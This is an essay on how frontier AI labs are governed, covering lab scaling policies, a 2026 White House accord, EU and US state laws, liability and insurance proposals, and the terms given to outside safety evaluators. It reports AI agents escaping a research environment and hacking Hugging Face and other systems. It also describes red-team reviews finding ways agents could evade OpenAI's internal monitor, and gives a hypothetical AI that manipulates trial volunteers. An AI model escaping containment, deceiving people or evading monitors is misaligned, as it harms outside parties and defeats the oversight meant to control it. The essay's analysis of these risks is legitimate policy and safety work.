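The essay suggests that the US government might eventually block the influence of utilitarians inside AI companies. That would penalise people for their moral beliefs and leave the decision to other unelected employees. Saunders's requirement that people without a financial stake take part in dangerous decisions is a better safeguard because it doesn't require finding out what the staff privately believe.

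## What rules bind a developer whose work could cause a catastrophe?

The most detailed rules for developers whose work could cause a catastrophe are ones the labs wrote for themselves and can change. Laws in force in Europe and California require developers to plan for the danger and report serious accidents, but don't make them prove that a model is safe before they train it. Courts can also order a company to pay for harm it has caused, but this threat is weakest for the worst disasters, because no company could pay for them.

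### How a scaling policy works

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. It links safeguards to capability thresholds, which describe what a dangerous model could do. One threshold is the ability to give someone with an ordinary science degree substantial help in making a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic tests new models for this ability and applies stricter safeguards if it can't rule the ability out. These include filters that block dangerous answers and better security against theft of the model. Anthropic applied these safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though its tests had not confirmed this.

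Under the old policy, if Anthropic reached a threshold before its safeguards were ready, it would hold the model back and, if necessary, stop training more capable ones until the safeguards caught up. But from 2024, Anthropic could lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold without similar safeguards, on the grounds that it would then be adding little to the total risk. To do so, it would have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

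### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

The revised policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and many of the strictest safeguards are now only industry recommendations. Anthropic still promises regular public reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases. It also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress. It would delay development if it thought the risk of catastrophe was significant and believed it was well ahead of its rivals, but it could continue if they were close behind.

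According to FoxxeLabs' *AI Safety Crisis*, Anthropic mainly argued that the world could become less safe if responsible developers paused while less careful ones continued. The company also said that the thresholds had proved hard to measure and that some safeguards, such as protecting a model from the most capable governments' spies, were beyond any single company.

The argument about rivals has some merit, since a careful lab in the two-lab game gets the worst result if its rival rushes. But Anthropic could have promised to pause whenever its main rivals did, with an outside body checking that everyone had stopped. This would have kept it from being left behind and put some pressure on the others. Under the revised policy, Anthropic itself judges how far ahead it is, and it has commercial reasons to think its lead is small.

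*AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group, reports a different complaint from Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist. She said the policy had always concentrated on future catastrophes at the expense of harm that AI was already doing, and that Anthropic was now dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. The safeguards on Opus 4 were more than a veneer, since they cost money and blocked some legitimate questions. But nobody outside the company could have enforced the old promise to pause. The promise was useful because it was public, so staff, journalists and rivals could object if Anthropic broke it.

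### What other labs will do if a rival goes ahead

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, sets two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm that the risks have changed and conclude that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It must also announce that it is relaxing them and stay more protective than the rival.

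The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework were vaguer. They presented their safeguards partly as recommendations for the industry, since one company's precautions do little good if others take none. Google DeepMind's own use of the safeguards could depend on whether other developers adopted something similar.

OpenAI's conditions are the most specific of the three, and outsiders could check at least whether it had announced a change. But a lab that stays only a little more careful than its least careful rival will still be careless if that rival is careless enough. All three policies therefore let the least cautious serious competitor influence everyone's standards. A lab that sincerely thinks the danger is exaggerated could start lowering those standards without breaking any of its own promises.

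### The White House Accord

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents from several labs had broken into outside computer systems. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed that companies training frontier models should have four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

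1. Staff monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure it does not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

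This structure is sensible and resembles the way banks check their own accounts. If engineers turned off a monitor to save time, the internal team should notice, and if the internal team kept quiet, the auditor might find out. But the signers set no level of risk at which a company has to stop. A board committee could learn that a model was extremely dangerous, confirm that every monitor was working, and approve the next training run.

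Nothing in the accord forces a company to comply. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei described the accord as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The signers acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Until then, the best hope of enforcement may be American consumer law, which forbids deceptive claims. The Federal Trade Commission could bring a case against a company that advertised its audits and then skipped them.

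In August, the government had already arranged another voluntary system that lets it review frontier models. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the companies that met at the White House agreed to the system, but that the administration did not plan to publish it. Secrecy makes less sense for the rules on which models need a review than for a test that might help someone build a weapon. If the rules are secret, nobody outside the arrangement can tell whether a company has followed them.

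### What the law requires

Three laws deal directly with catastrophic risk from frontier models. California's is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called by its bill number, SB 53. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the state amended in 2026 to bring it closer to California's.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
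|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the strictest duties | Developers of models with "systemic risk", normally those trained with more than 10^25 operations | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Much the same as in California |
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, protect it from theft, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models, report critical incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents within 72 hours |
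| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Status in December 2026 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

The European law is the strictest because it requires developers to reduce the risks, whatever they promise in their own policies. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice. In 2025, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *The Week in AI Governance* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had committed to sign the code, xAI had accepted only its safety chapter, and Meta had refused to sign. Meta still had to obey the law and find another way to show that it complied.

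SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of several dangers, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Large developers have to describe how they assess and limit these risks, including risks from models they use only internally. They normally have 15 days to report a critical incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers.

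California's SB 53 makes the labs' voluntary promises partly enforceable. If a developer releases a model without the outside tests its published framework requires, the state can seek a fine. But the developer writes the framework and may revise it as long as it publishes the change with a justification. The threat of a fine also gives developers a reason to promise less. Anthropic weakened its policy two months after the law took effect, though it gave other reasons and the timing doesn't prove a connection.

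The size of the fines matters too. California's maximum is $1 million, and Anthropic raised more than $80 billion when it went public. A European fine could hurt a large developer, since 3% of $50 billion in revenue would be $1.5 billion.

The summer's hacks exposed another weakness in the law. Europe's AI Office, which supervises frontier models, asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents that had hacked outside organisations, an inquiry mentioned in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Legal experts dispute whether the AI Act applies. One likely reason is that the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, which is when some of the agents escaped. SB 53 does cover internal use, but a loss of control counts as a critical incident mainly when it injures or kills someone. If a model breaks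 into a company's servers and hurts nobody, the incident may not qualify, even though it shows that the developer's containment has failed.

Federal law could also override American state AI laws. *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), listed in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, proposes this, but the proposal was not yet law in July. A leaked draft bill from Anthropic would also have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubted it was clearly better than passing nothing. As of mid-November, Congress had not passed binding federal rules to replace the state laws.

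### When reasonable care isn't enough

Victims of a disaster can sue, but whether they win may depend on which of two legal rules the court applies. Suppose a lab tests an AI agent in a sealed environment, with every precaution that careful developers normally take. The agent finds a flaw nobody knew about, reaches the internet and disables a city's power grid. The blackout kills 120 people, and the total harm comes to $3 billion.

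Under *negligence*, the victims have to prove that the lab failed to take reasonable care and that proper care would have prevented the harm. The lab did what other careful labs do, so it probably pays nothing. In a 2024 essay, *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares this to a driver who hits someone with a large car. The court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a big car or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Likewise, a court probably wouldn't ask whether the lab should have built such an agent at all.

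Under *strict liability*, the lab owes the victims $3 billion if they show that its activity was abnormally dangerous and that this danger caused the harm. They don't have to show that the lab made a mistake. American courts already apply strict liability to blasting with dynamite and keeping wild animals. Weil thinks they should also apply it to powerful AI systems that their developers don't understand, though no court seems to have done so as of early December 2026.

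The rule also affects what the lab does before the accident. Suppose the test had a 1% chance of causing this disaster, for an expected harm of $30 million, and an experimental monitoring system would cost $10 million and halve that chance. Under negligence, the lab has little financial reason to buy the monitor, because no other lab uses one and a court would not expect it. Under strict liability, the monitor would save the lab $15 million in expected payments. The test would still cost the lab $25 million on average, so if the results were worth only $20 million, the lab would have a financial reason to wait for a cheaper or better safeguard, even if no regulator had ordered a delay.

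Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to the statute quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The lab in the example couldn't use that defense, but it could still argue that it had been careful.

### The Future of Life Institute's bill

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (July 2026) proposes a model bill, a draft that legislators can adapt. Under its strict liability rule, a frontier developer would pay for any catastrophic harm its model caused, even if the developer had been careful. Harm would count as catastrophic if it included at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. These totals could come from one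 event or build up over any 12 months. The number of deaths in the blackout would be enough for it to qualify.

The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations and powerful enough to cause such harm. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, victims could collect the whole sum from any of them, and the developers would then divide the cost according to how much each contributed to the harm. Companies that only used the model would be exempt from this new liability, and a developer could not require them by contract to cover its losses. Ordinary negligence law would still apply to everyone.

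Putting liability on the developer makes sense because a hospital or small business that buys access to a model can't inspect how the lab trained it. Victims can't either, which is a large part of the case for strict liability. But the bill could leave two gaps. Its limit based on computing power would not cover a dangerous model if better methods let someone train it with less. The bill also would not apply to an incident that does little damage but reveals a terrible danger, so a lab could have many of these before anyone had to pay under it.

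### The lawsuits over loss of control

Most of the recent lawsuits stem from an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a research environment and attacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it.

| Date in 2026 | Who sued | Defendants | Main legal basis | What they want |
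|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September | Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | OpenAI | Computer crime and unfair competition laws | A court order against unauthorised access and unfair practices |
| 12 November | Public Citizen and three other non-profits | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX | Unfair competition law and public nuisance | A halt to new frontier models |
| Announced 16 November | California's attorney general | OpenAI | Unfair competition law and public nuisance | Court orders and civil penalties |

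The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of deliberately removing safeguards from models during experiments, and of missing or ignoring several weeks of signs that agents had escaped. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of obstructing its investigation by handing over little more than public information and redacted messages. If the state can prove that OpenAI missed these warnings, it won't need strict liability, since ignoring them would be careless by almost any standard.

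The group behind the September suit claims a more unusual harm, saying it had to divert staff and money to deal with the incident (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It also argues that OpenAI saves money by leaving others to pay for defences against its agents. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

The non-profits have brought the most ambitious case. They want a judge to stop five companies from developing or deploying new models, as the Associated Press' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* (2026) reported. Their main evidence of danger, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), includes the companies' own warnings, such as Elon Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon". The companies can't easily call the danger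 imaginary after giving these warnings, but the warnings don't show that building AI is illegal. Using them as evidence could also lead executives to say less about risk. No court had ruled on the case by 13 November.

The plaintiffs in these suits mostly seek court orders that would prevent a catastrophe, which is an advantage when the possible harm is too large to repair. None of them seeks compensation for a catastrophe. But laws written to stop unfair business practices give a judge little help in deciding how dangerous an unbuilt model is.

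Litigation may already have had some effect. In September Florida's attorney general asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had since paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place. OpenAI may have done this because of the lawsuit or because of the hacks themselves. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI is also a defendant in a suit that accuses it, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX's AI company of illegally agreeing to slow development.

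Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*). These cases may begin to answer it, but they concern harm that a large company could easily pay for.

### Harm too large to pay for

Liability makes a company treat other people's losses as its own, but it stops working when those losses exceed everything the company has, or when nobody survives to sue. If a court awarded $5 million for each death, an accident that killed a million people would cost $5 trillion, more than three times Anthropic's value when it went public. That would bankrupt the company. Killing two million people would cost it nothing extra, so it would have no financial reason to prefer the smaller disaster.

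A company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has less financial reason to spend on safety. Suppose a lab and its insurers can pay at most $100 billion, and one project has a 1% chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster. The expected harm to the public is $50 billion, but the lab and its insurers expect to pay only $1 billion. If they considered only money, they would not spend $2 billion on a safeguard that removed the danger entirely.

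One proposal is a law requiring labs to hold a large **insurance** policy before they train or release a frontier model. Insurers would have a reason to inspect the labs and charge careless ones more, so carelessness would cost money before any accident. Weil points out that regulators would need to estimate the most harm a system could do, and that insurers would need better tests to price the policies. An insurer pays only up to the policy's limit, so it has no more reason than the lab to worry about harm beyond that. The non-profits' complaint cites a filing in which Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

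The nuclear industry has a version of this system. The Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 American law, helps accident victims recover money but caps what plant operators can owe. Weil thinks a cap makes sense if the purpose is to compensate people, but would be wrong for AI because it reduces the incentive to prevent the largest accidents.

Weil himself proposes **punitive damages for near misses**. He imagines an AI system that can't honestly recruit enough volunteers for a drug trial it is running, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. Ordinary damages would pay for their injuries. Weil would add a much larger sum for the catastrophe the company had risked, because the incident shows that the system deceives people when this helps it reach a goal, and a more cunning system might have waited for a chance to escape human control.

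The method depends on how common near misses are. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, a company can pay one-thousandth of the catastrophe's cost after each near miss. If each payment is limited to $100 billion, the payments could then cover a disaster costing up to $100 trillion. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, they could cover up to $1 trillion. Covering a disaster that killed a million people, valued at $5 million each, would take at least 50 near misses. Covering human extinction, valued in the same crude way, would take about 400,000.

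The number of recent incidents gives Weil's idea some support, since the non-profits' complaint refers to reports of thousands of unauthorised attacks and similar events. But many of these incidents may reveal little about the chance of a catastrophe, and the most dangerous kind of model would hide its intentions and give no warning. American constitutional law is also an obstacle, because the Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages will be acceptable. If the trial's victims received $20 million, a punitive award would normally have to stay below $200 million, far less than the $5 billion expected loss from a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $5 trillion disaster.

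**Licensing** avoids the problem of payment by acting before the harm. A regulator would have to approve a model before its developer could train or release it, much as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Weil regards this as a backstop in case near misses turn out to be rare. He doubts that a regulator can write rules that ensure safety when nobody knows how to make very powerful AI safe. This is a good objection to a checklist, but it is weaker against a licence because the regulator can require the developer to prove that its model is safe, and refuse approval if it can't. If no developer can, licensing amounts to a ban. For a risk of extinction, licensing is still the most promising of the three because it doesn't rely on survivors to claim compensation. It could also give the public some of the say it now lacks over the danger.

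### Would these rules hold back useful AI?

Critics of strict liability expect it to slow innovation. Weil replies that it would do so only when the expected harm approached the benefits, which is when developers ought to slow down. Customers who valued a product enough could pay a higher price to cover the risk. This reply is weaker when some of the benefits go to people who never pay. Suppose the $20 million test in the earlier example would also have led to medical research worth $50 million to the public. The lab would cancel the test to avoid $25 million in costs, and society would lose a project whose benefits exceeded its dangers. Governments could pay for such benefits directly, through research grants or prizes, without making accident victims bear the cost.

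Liability can also fail to prevent harms that it should. Weil admits that it does little about a winner-take-all race or labs' tendency to spend too little on safety research. It would also do little to restrain a state that built dangerous AI itself, because governments usually can't be sued without their consent.

Open-weight models are the hardest case. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, a developer would be strictly liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe that its model, or someone's altered version of it, caused within five years of release. Opponents can object that the developer can't control what strangers do with a copy, and that few companies would release a powerful model on those terms, which might leave only the richest labs in control of frontier AI. Supporters can answer that a developer who can't recall a model should be especially careful before releasing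 it, and that the bill would not apply to smaller open models. Both sides are probably right about the bill's effect, so they disagree over whether open frontier models are worth the danger.

A rule that applied in only one country could also move the danger elsewhere. Developers might relocate, and the rule could be hard to enforce against foreign companies. If a Chinese open model caused a disaster in the United States, American victims could win in court and still collect almost nothing, because the developer might have few assets there. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce one another's judgments. Without such a treaty, an American company would have to consider five years of possible claims before releasing an open model, while a foreign competitor could release a similar one at much less risk to itself.

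## Does control of models and computing power let labs set the terms of safety research?

Labs largely set the terms of safety research through their control of models and computing power. A lab decides who may study its unreleased models, what they may examine and for how long, and it can usually remove information from what they publish. Outside researchers have more freedom with models that are on sale or free to download, but by then any dangerous flaw has reached the public.

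### Who has the people and the computing power?

Most people who work full-time on technical safety seem to work outside the labs. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 600 full-time people in technical safety, twice as many as in 2022, and another 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. About 90 of the 600 worked at frontier labs: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta.

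These numbers are rough. The author looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made what the author calls an intuitive guess. The count leaves out people who work on safety only part of the time, which probably matters most at the labs. One reader noticed that the author's revisions to past years always went up, and suggested that the true total could be 50–100% higher, which would make it 900 to 1,200.

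The post compares growth rates but has no matching count of capabilities researchers. Technical safety staff grew by about 21% a year, while another reader, using other data, estimated that capabilities staff grew by 30–40%. If both rates held, the number of capabilities researchers per safety researcher would double every five to ten years.

Computing power is much more concentrated. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives figures on how the company divides its own. Safety work used about 6% of the company's computing power for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research done by AI systems used about 12%, though the two categories may overlap.

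The 6% figure covers a single week and uses Anthropic's own definition of safety. Training a model to follow instructions could count as either safety or capabilities work, as the history of RLHF shows, so a small change in the definition could change the figure a lot. The figure also doesn't cover other labs. In an interview that Mowshowitz quotes, Sam Altman said of OpenAI, "We've shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring, which could mean 2% or 20%.

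Even a small share of a lab's computing power is worth a lot of money. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If half of that went to research and development, safety's 6% would come to $300 million a quarter, or $1.2 billion a year. If each of the 500 or so technical safety researchers outside the labs cost $400,000 a year, including computing, together they would cost $200 million a year. The half and the $400,000 are assumptions, but their combined error would have to be a factor of six to make the two totals equal.

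So the labs have fewer of the researchers but far more of the machines, and outsiders have to bargain for access.

### Why does the lab get the better deal?

Suppose cooperation between a lab and an independent evaluator is worth 10 in all. The lab gets advice and credibility, and the evaluator gets to examine a frontier model and tell people what it found. If they can't agree, the lab can still test the model itself and release it, which is worth 6 to the lab. The evaluator has nothing to study without the lab, so it gets 0. Cooperation adds 4 to what they would have separately. If they split the 4 evenly, the lab ends up with 8 and the evaluator with 2.

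The points mostly represent terms rather than money, such as an extra month of access or the right to publish an embarrassing result. The evaluator gets less because it loses more if the talks fail, not because its work is worse.

Now suppose the law forbids the lab to release a model without outside testing. The lab's fallback drops to 0, cooperation adds the full 10, and an even split gives each side 5. Other changes to the fallbacks have different effects:

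| Situation | Lab's fallback | Evaluator's fallback | Lab gets | Evaluator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law requires a test | 6 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| The law requires a test by this evaluator | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| The law requires a test, but another evaluator would do it on very easy terms | 9 | 0 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| No law requires a test, but the evaluator has other useful work | 6 | 2 | 7 | 3 |

The third row suggests that a testing law will do little to improve the terms of safety research if labs can choose their own evaluators, because a lab can pick whichever one asks for the least. Competition between evaluators also lets labs do this where no law requires testing.

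Real negotiations are friendlier than this, because many people at the labs want a thorough test. Public opinion can also make a lab's fallback of grading its own safety less attractive. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, fewer people were likely to believe a lab that did so, and by mid-September both Anthropic and OpenAI had promised outsiders much deeper access. Public pressure can't fully explain these promises, though, since Anthropic had already let an evaluator in that March.

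### OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team

Safety staff inside a lab also bargain, mostly over computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out within four years how to align AI systems much smarter than people. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured, to be used over those four years.

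The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, not a fifth of what it bought later. You finds that OpenAI's spending on computing has been tripling every year. If its computing power had grown as quickly, the promised amount would have fallen from 20% of the total in 2023 to under 7% in 2024 and about 2% in 2025.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team that month and moved its remaining members to other groups. People familiar with the team told Fortune that it had never received close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. They also said that OpenAI had never made clear how to calculate the 20%.

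Fortune's sources were anonymous, but Leike made a similar complaint under his own name, and OpenAI does not seem to have published figures that would contradict them. The case shows that a public promise is worth little if nobody can measure whether the company has kept it. It also shows that safety staff can leave and explain why when a lab breaks a promise. Doing so did some damage to OpenAI's reputation but did not get the team any chips.

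Some people on safety forums conclude from this that labs generally fund safety work until it becomes expensive, then drop it. Others, more sympathetic to safety work inside labs, reply that capabilities teams strongly object to delayed releases but barely notice losing 5% of their chips, so safety researchers can get far more resources than outsiders can, as long as their work doesn't delay anything. Critics answer that research that never causes delays may mainly serve as good publicity.

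Anthropic's 6% fits both views. A delay is a better test of a lab's priorities. In 2026, OpenAI paused training of its Astra model for two weeks, while a larger run stayed on hold. Altman said that unreleased models had shown "various degrees of misalignment". But the company was also dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack, so the pause is weak evidence of what it would do without outside scrutiny.

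A promise like the one to the Superalignment team could still be good policy if a lab kept it. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customers. A lab that commits to a fixed share for safety must do so without knowing how useful the research will be. Among the fixed shares that Gan tested, committing early had little downside unless the safety work also advanced capabilities.

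Labs can give safety research more computing power without taking it from capabilities research. In one modeled scenario, moving it from customers to safety research, with more moved early on, cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. When the chance started at 25%, it fell to 14%. Both results were within a percentage point of those from the best rule tested that also cut capabilities research. The starting risks and the effect of computing power on safety are assumptions, so the model can't be used to estimate how much a real lab would gain. But the results suggest that a lab can't justify a small safety budget just by citing the race with other labs, since it could give up some sales without slowing its capabilities research.

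### What outside evaluators have to accept

Outside evaluators used to work mostly without access to labs' internal systems, testing models for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. In 2026 labs began to give a few of them that access. David Rein of METR, for example, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents (METR, 2026). He found new weaknesses, but none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report.

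That summer two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice when the data turned out to be incomplete, so they had six days in total. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) opens with a statement that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Such a statement is useful because the evaluators stake their reputation on the edited version.

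On 12 September Altman went further and promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as organisations that would work inside the company. Their terms differ, but all four work under limits that an employee would not face.

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
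| Subject | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
| Length | Four months, with six people | Six weeks, from early December |
| Limits on access | OpenAI sets the scope and approves which employees they may talk to | OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access |
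| Limits on publication | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI sees the report first and may request redactions; no results about models used only inside the company |
| What they may say about the limits | How redactions affected their conclusions | What they asked for, what OpenAI refused and how it mattered |

The rule on internal models is the most serious restriction in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. If Transluce finds that an unreleased model lies to its testers, it can say so in its full report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it can't tell the public, who would have to rely on the committee to act. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to this committee, which is better than having no appeal, but the committee is part of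 OpenAI's structure. OpenAI pays for the computing power and equipment but doesn't pay Transluce or its staff.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which include a rule about conversations. Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that a manager shortened a test to meet a release date. Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the test's records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip while still letting readers learn that something is missing.

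Another restriction is harder to defend. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint about a manager may well keep quiet as a result. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots", but that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to them and none could read the company's internal messages.

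OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. It has some good reasons to be cautious, because an outsider who can read everything could leak trade secrets or customers' data, and might later work for a rival. But these reasons don't explain why OpenAI promised employee-like access in September and then, in November, offered narrower access that Transluce says isn't comparable.

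Apollo said the terms did not meet its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. Its head of research complained that OpenAI had treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definite answer.

Apollo went ahead anyway, as the bargaining example predicts, because getting 2 is better than getting 0. But it secured the right to explain the limits in public, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the agreement, and has been using it. The lab's acceptance of this term suggests that it wanted more than an endorsement of its conduct.

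The assessors have different jobs. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz compares to contract work. METR will examine OpenAI's largest training run to use reinforcement learning. OpenAI chose the run, but METR has more freedom than Goodfire in one respect, because it can set its own priorities within that run.

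Anthropic's plan sounds more generous. The company says evaluators from several organisations will have access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, check its safety practices and report incidents. OpenAI's example is a reason to wait for the terms before giving Anthropic credit. Still, outsiders have already published at least one finding about Anthropic that alarmed people. NPR mentions that a recent report on how much AI was speeding up the company's model development led to calls for new regulation.

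### METR's review of OpenAI's monitoring

A review that METR published in October 2026 shows what outsiders can achieve with deep access to a company's systems. OpenAI uses a monitoring system to watch its internal AI agents. From 21 July to 11 August, David Rein of METR and Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research examined how much the system covered and whether an agent could get around it. The exercise was also a trial run for giving outsiders this kind of access, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

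Rein and Kaufman (2026) say in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that they could read OpenAI's code, internal documents and the monitor's instructions. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. Constantin (2026) reported in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* that Rein and Kaufman had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report, and METR published a shorter account ten weeks after the visit ended.

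They found several gaps, some of them new to OpenAI. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood have not checked the fixes. A week after METR published its account, OpenAI described its current monitoring in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). OpenAI and METR have agreed in principle on another assessment of the monitor.

Two people found these gaps at OpenAI in three weeks, though the company has far more staff and computing power than both their employers combined. That is a strong argument for giving outsiders access. The review depended on the code and the interviews, so it would have been very hard to do from outside. OpenAI deserves credit for allowing a review that was likely to embarrass it.

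The terms still left OpenAI in control of what happened after the visit. OpenAI removed some details before publication, and it had good reason to keep them secret, because instructions for avoiding a monitor could help an attacker or even end up in the text that future models learn from. But Rein and Kaufman had no right to return and test the repairs, so the public has only OpenAI's word that the problems METR reported are gone. Setting a date for a second visit before the first one would have solved this without revealing any secrets.

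### Would access rights, legal protection or public computing help most?

A **legal right of access** would improve outsiders' terms the most, because it is the only one of the three remedies that covers unreleased models. The EU AI Act provides part of such a right by letting the AI Office demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and appoint independent experts to do the work. University groups can't use this power, which belongs to the regulator, and the Act largely exempts research before a model goes on the market. EU law goes further for social media, letting approved researchers obtain data from the largest platforms to study the risks those platforms pose to society.

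A similar law for AI might let an approved evaluator spend eight weeks with any new frontier model, including models that a lab uses only internally. The regulator, not the lab, would choose the evaluator and settle disputes over redactions. A lab can reasonably object that each visitor might leak its secrets, but the METR review suggests that giving visitors company devices and an escort can keep this risk small.

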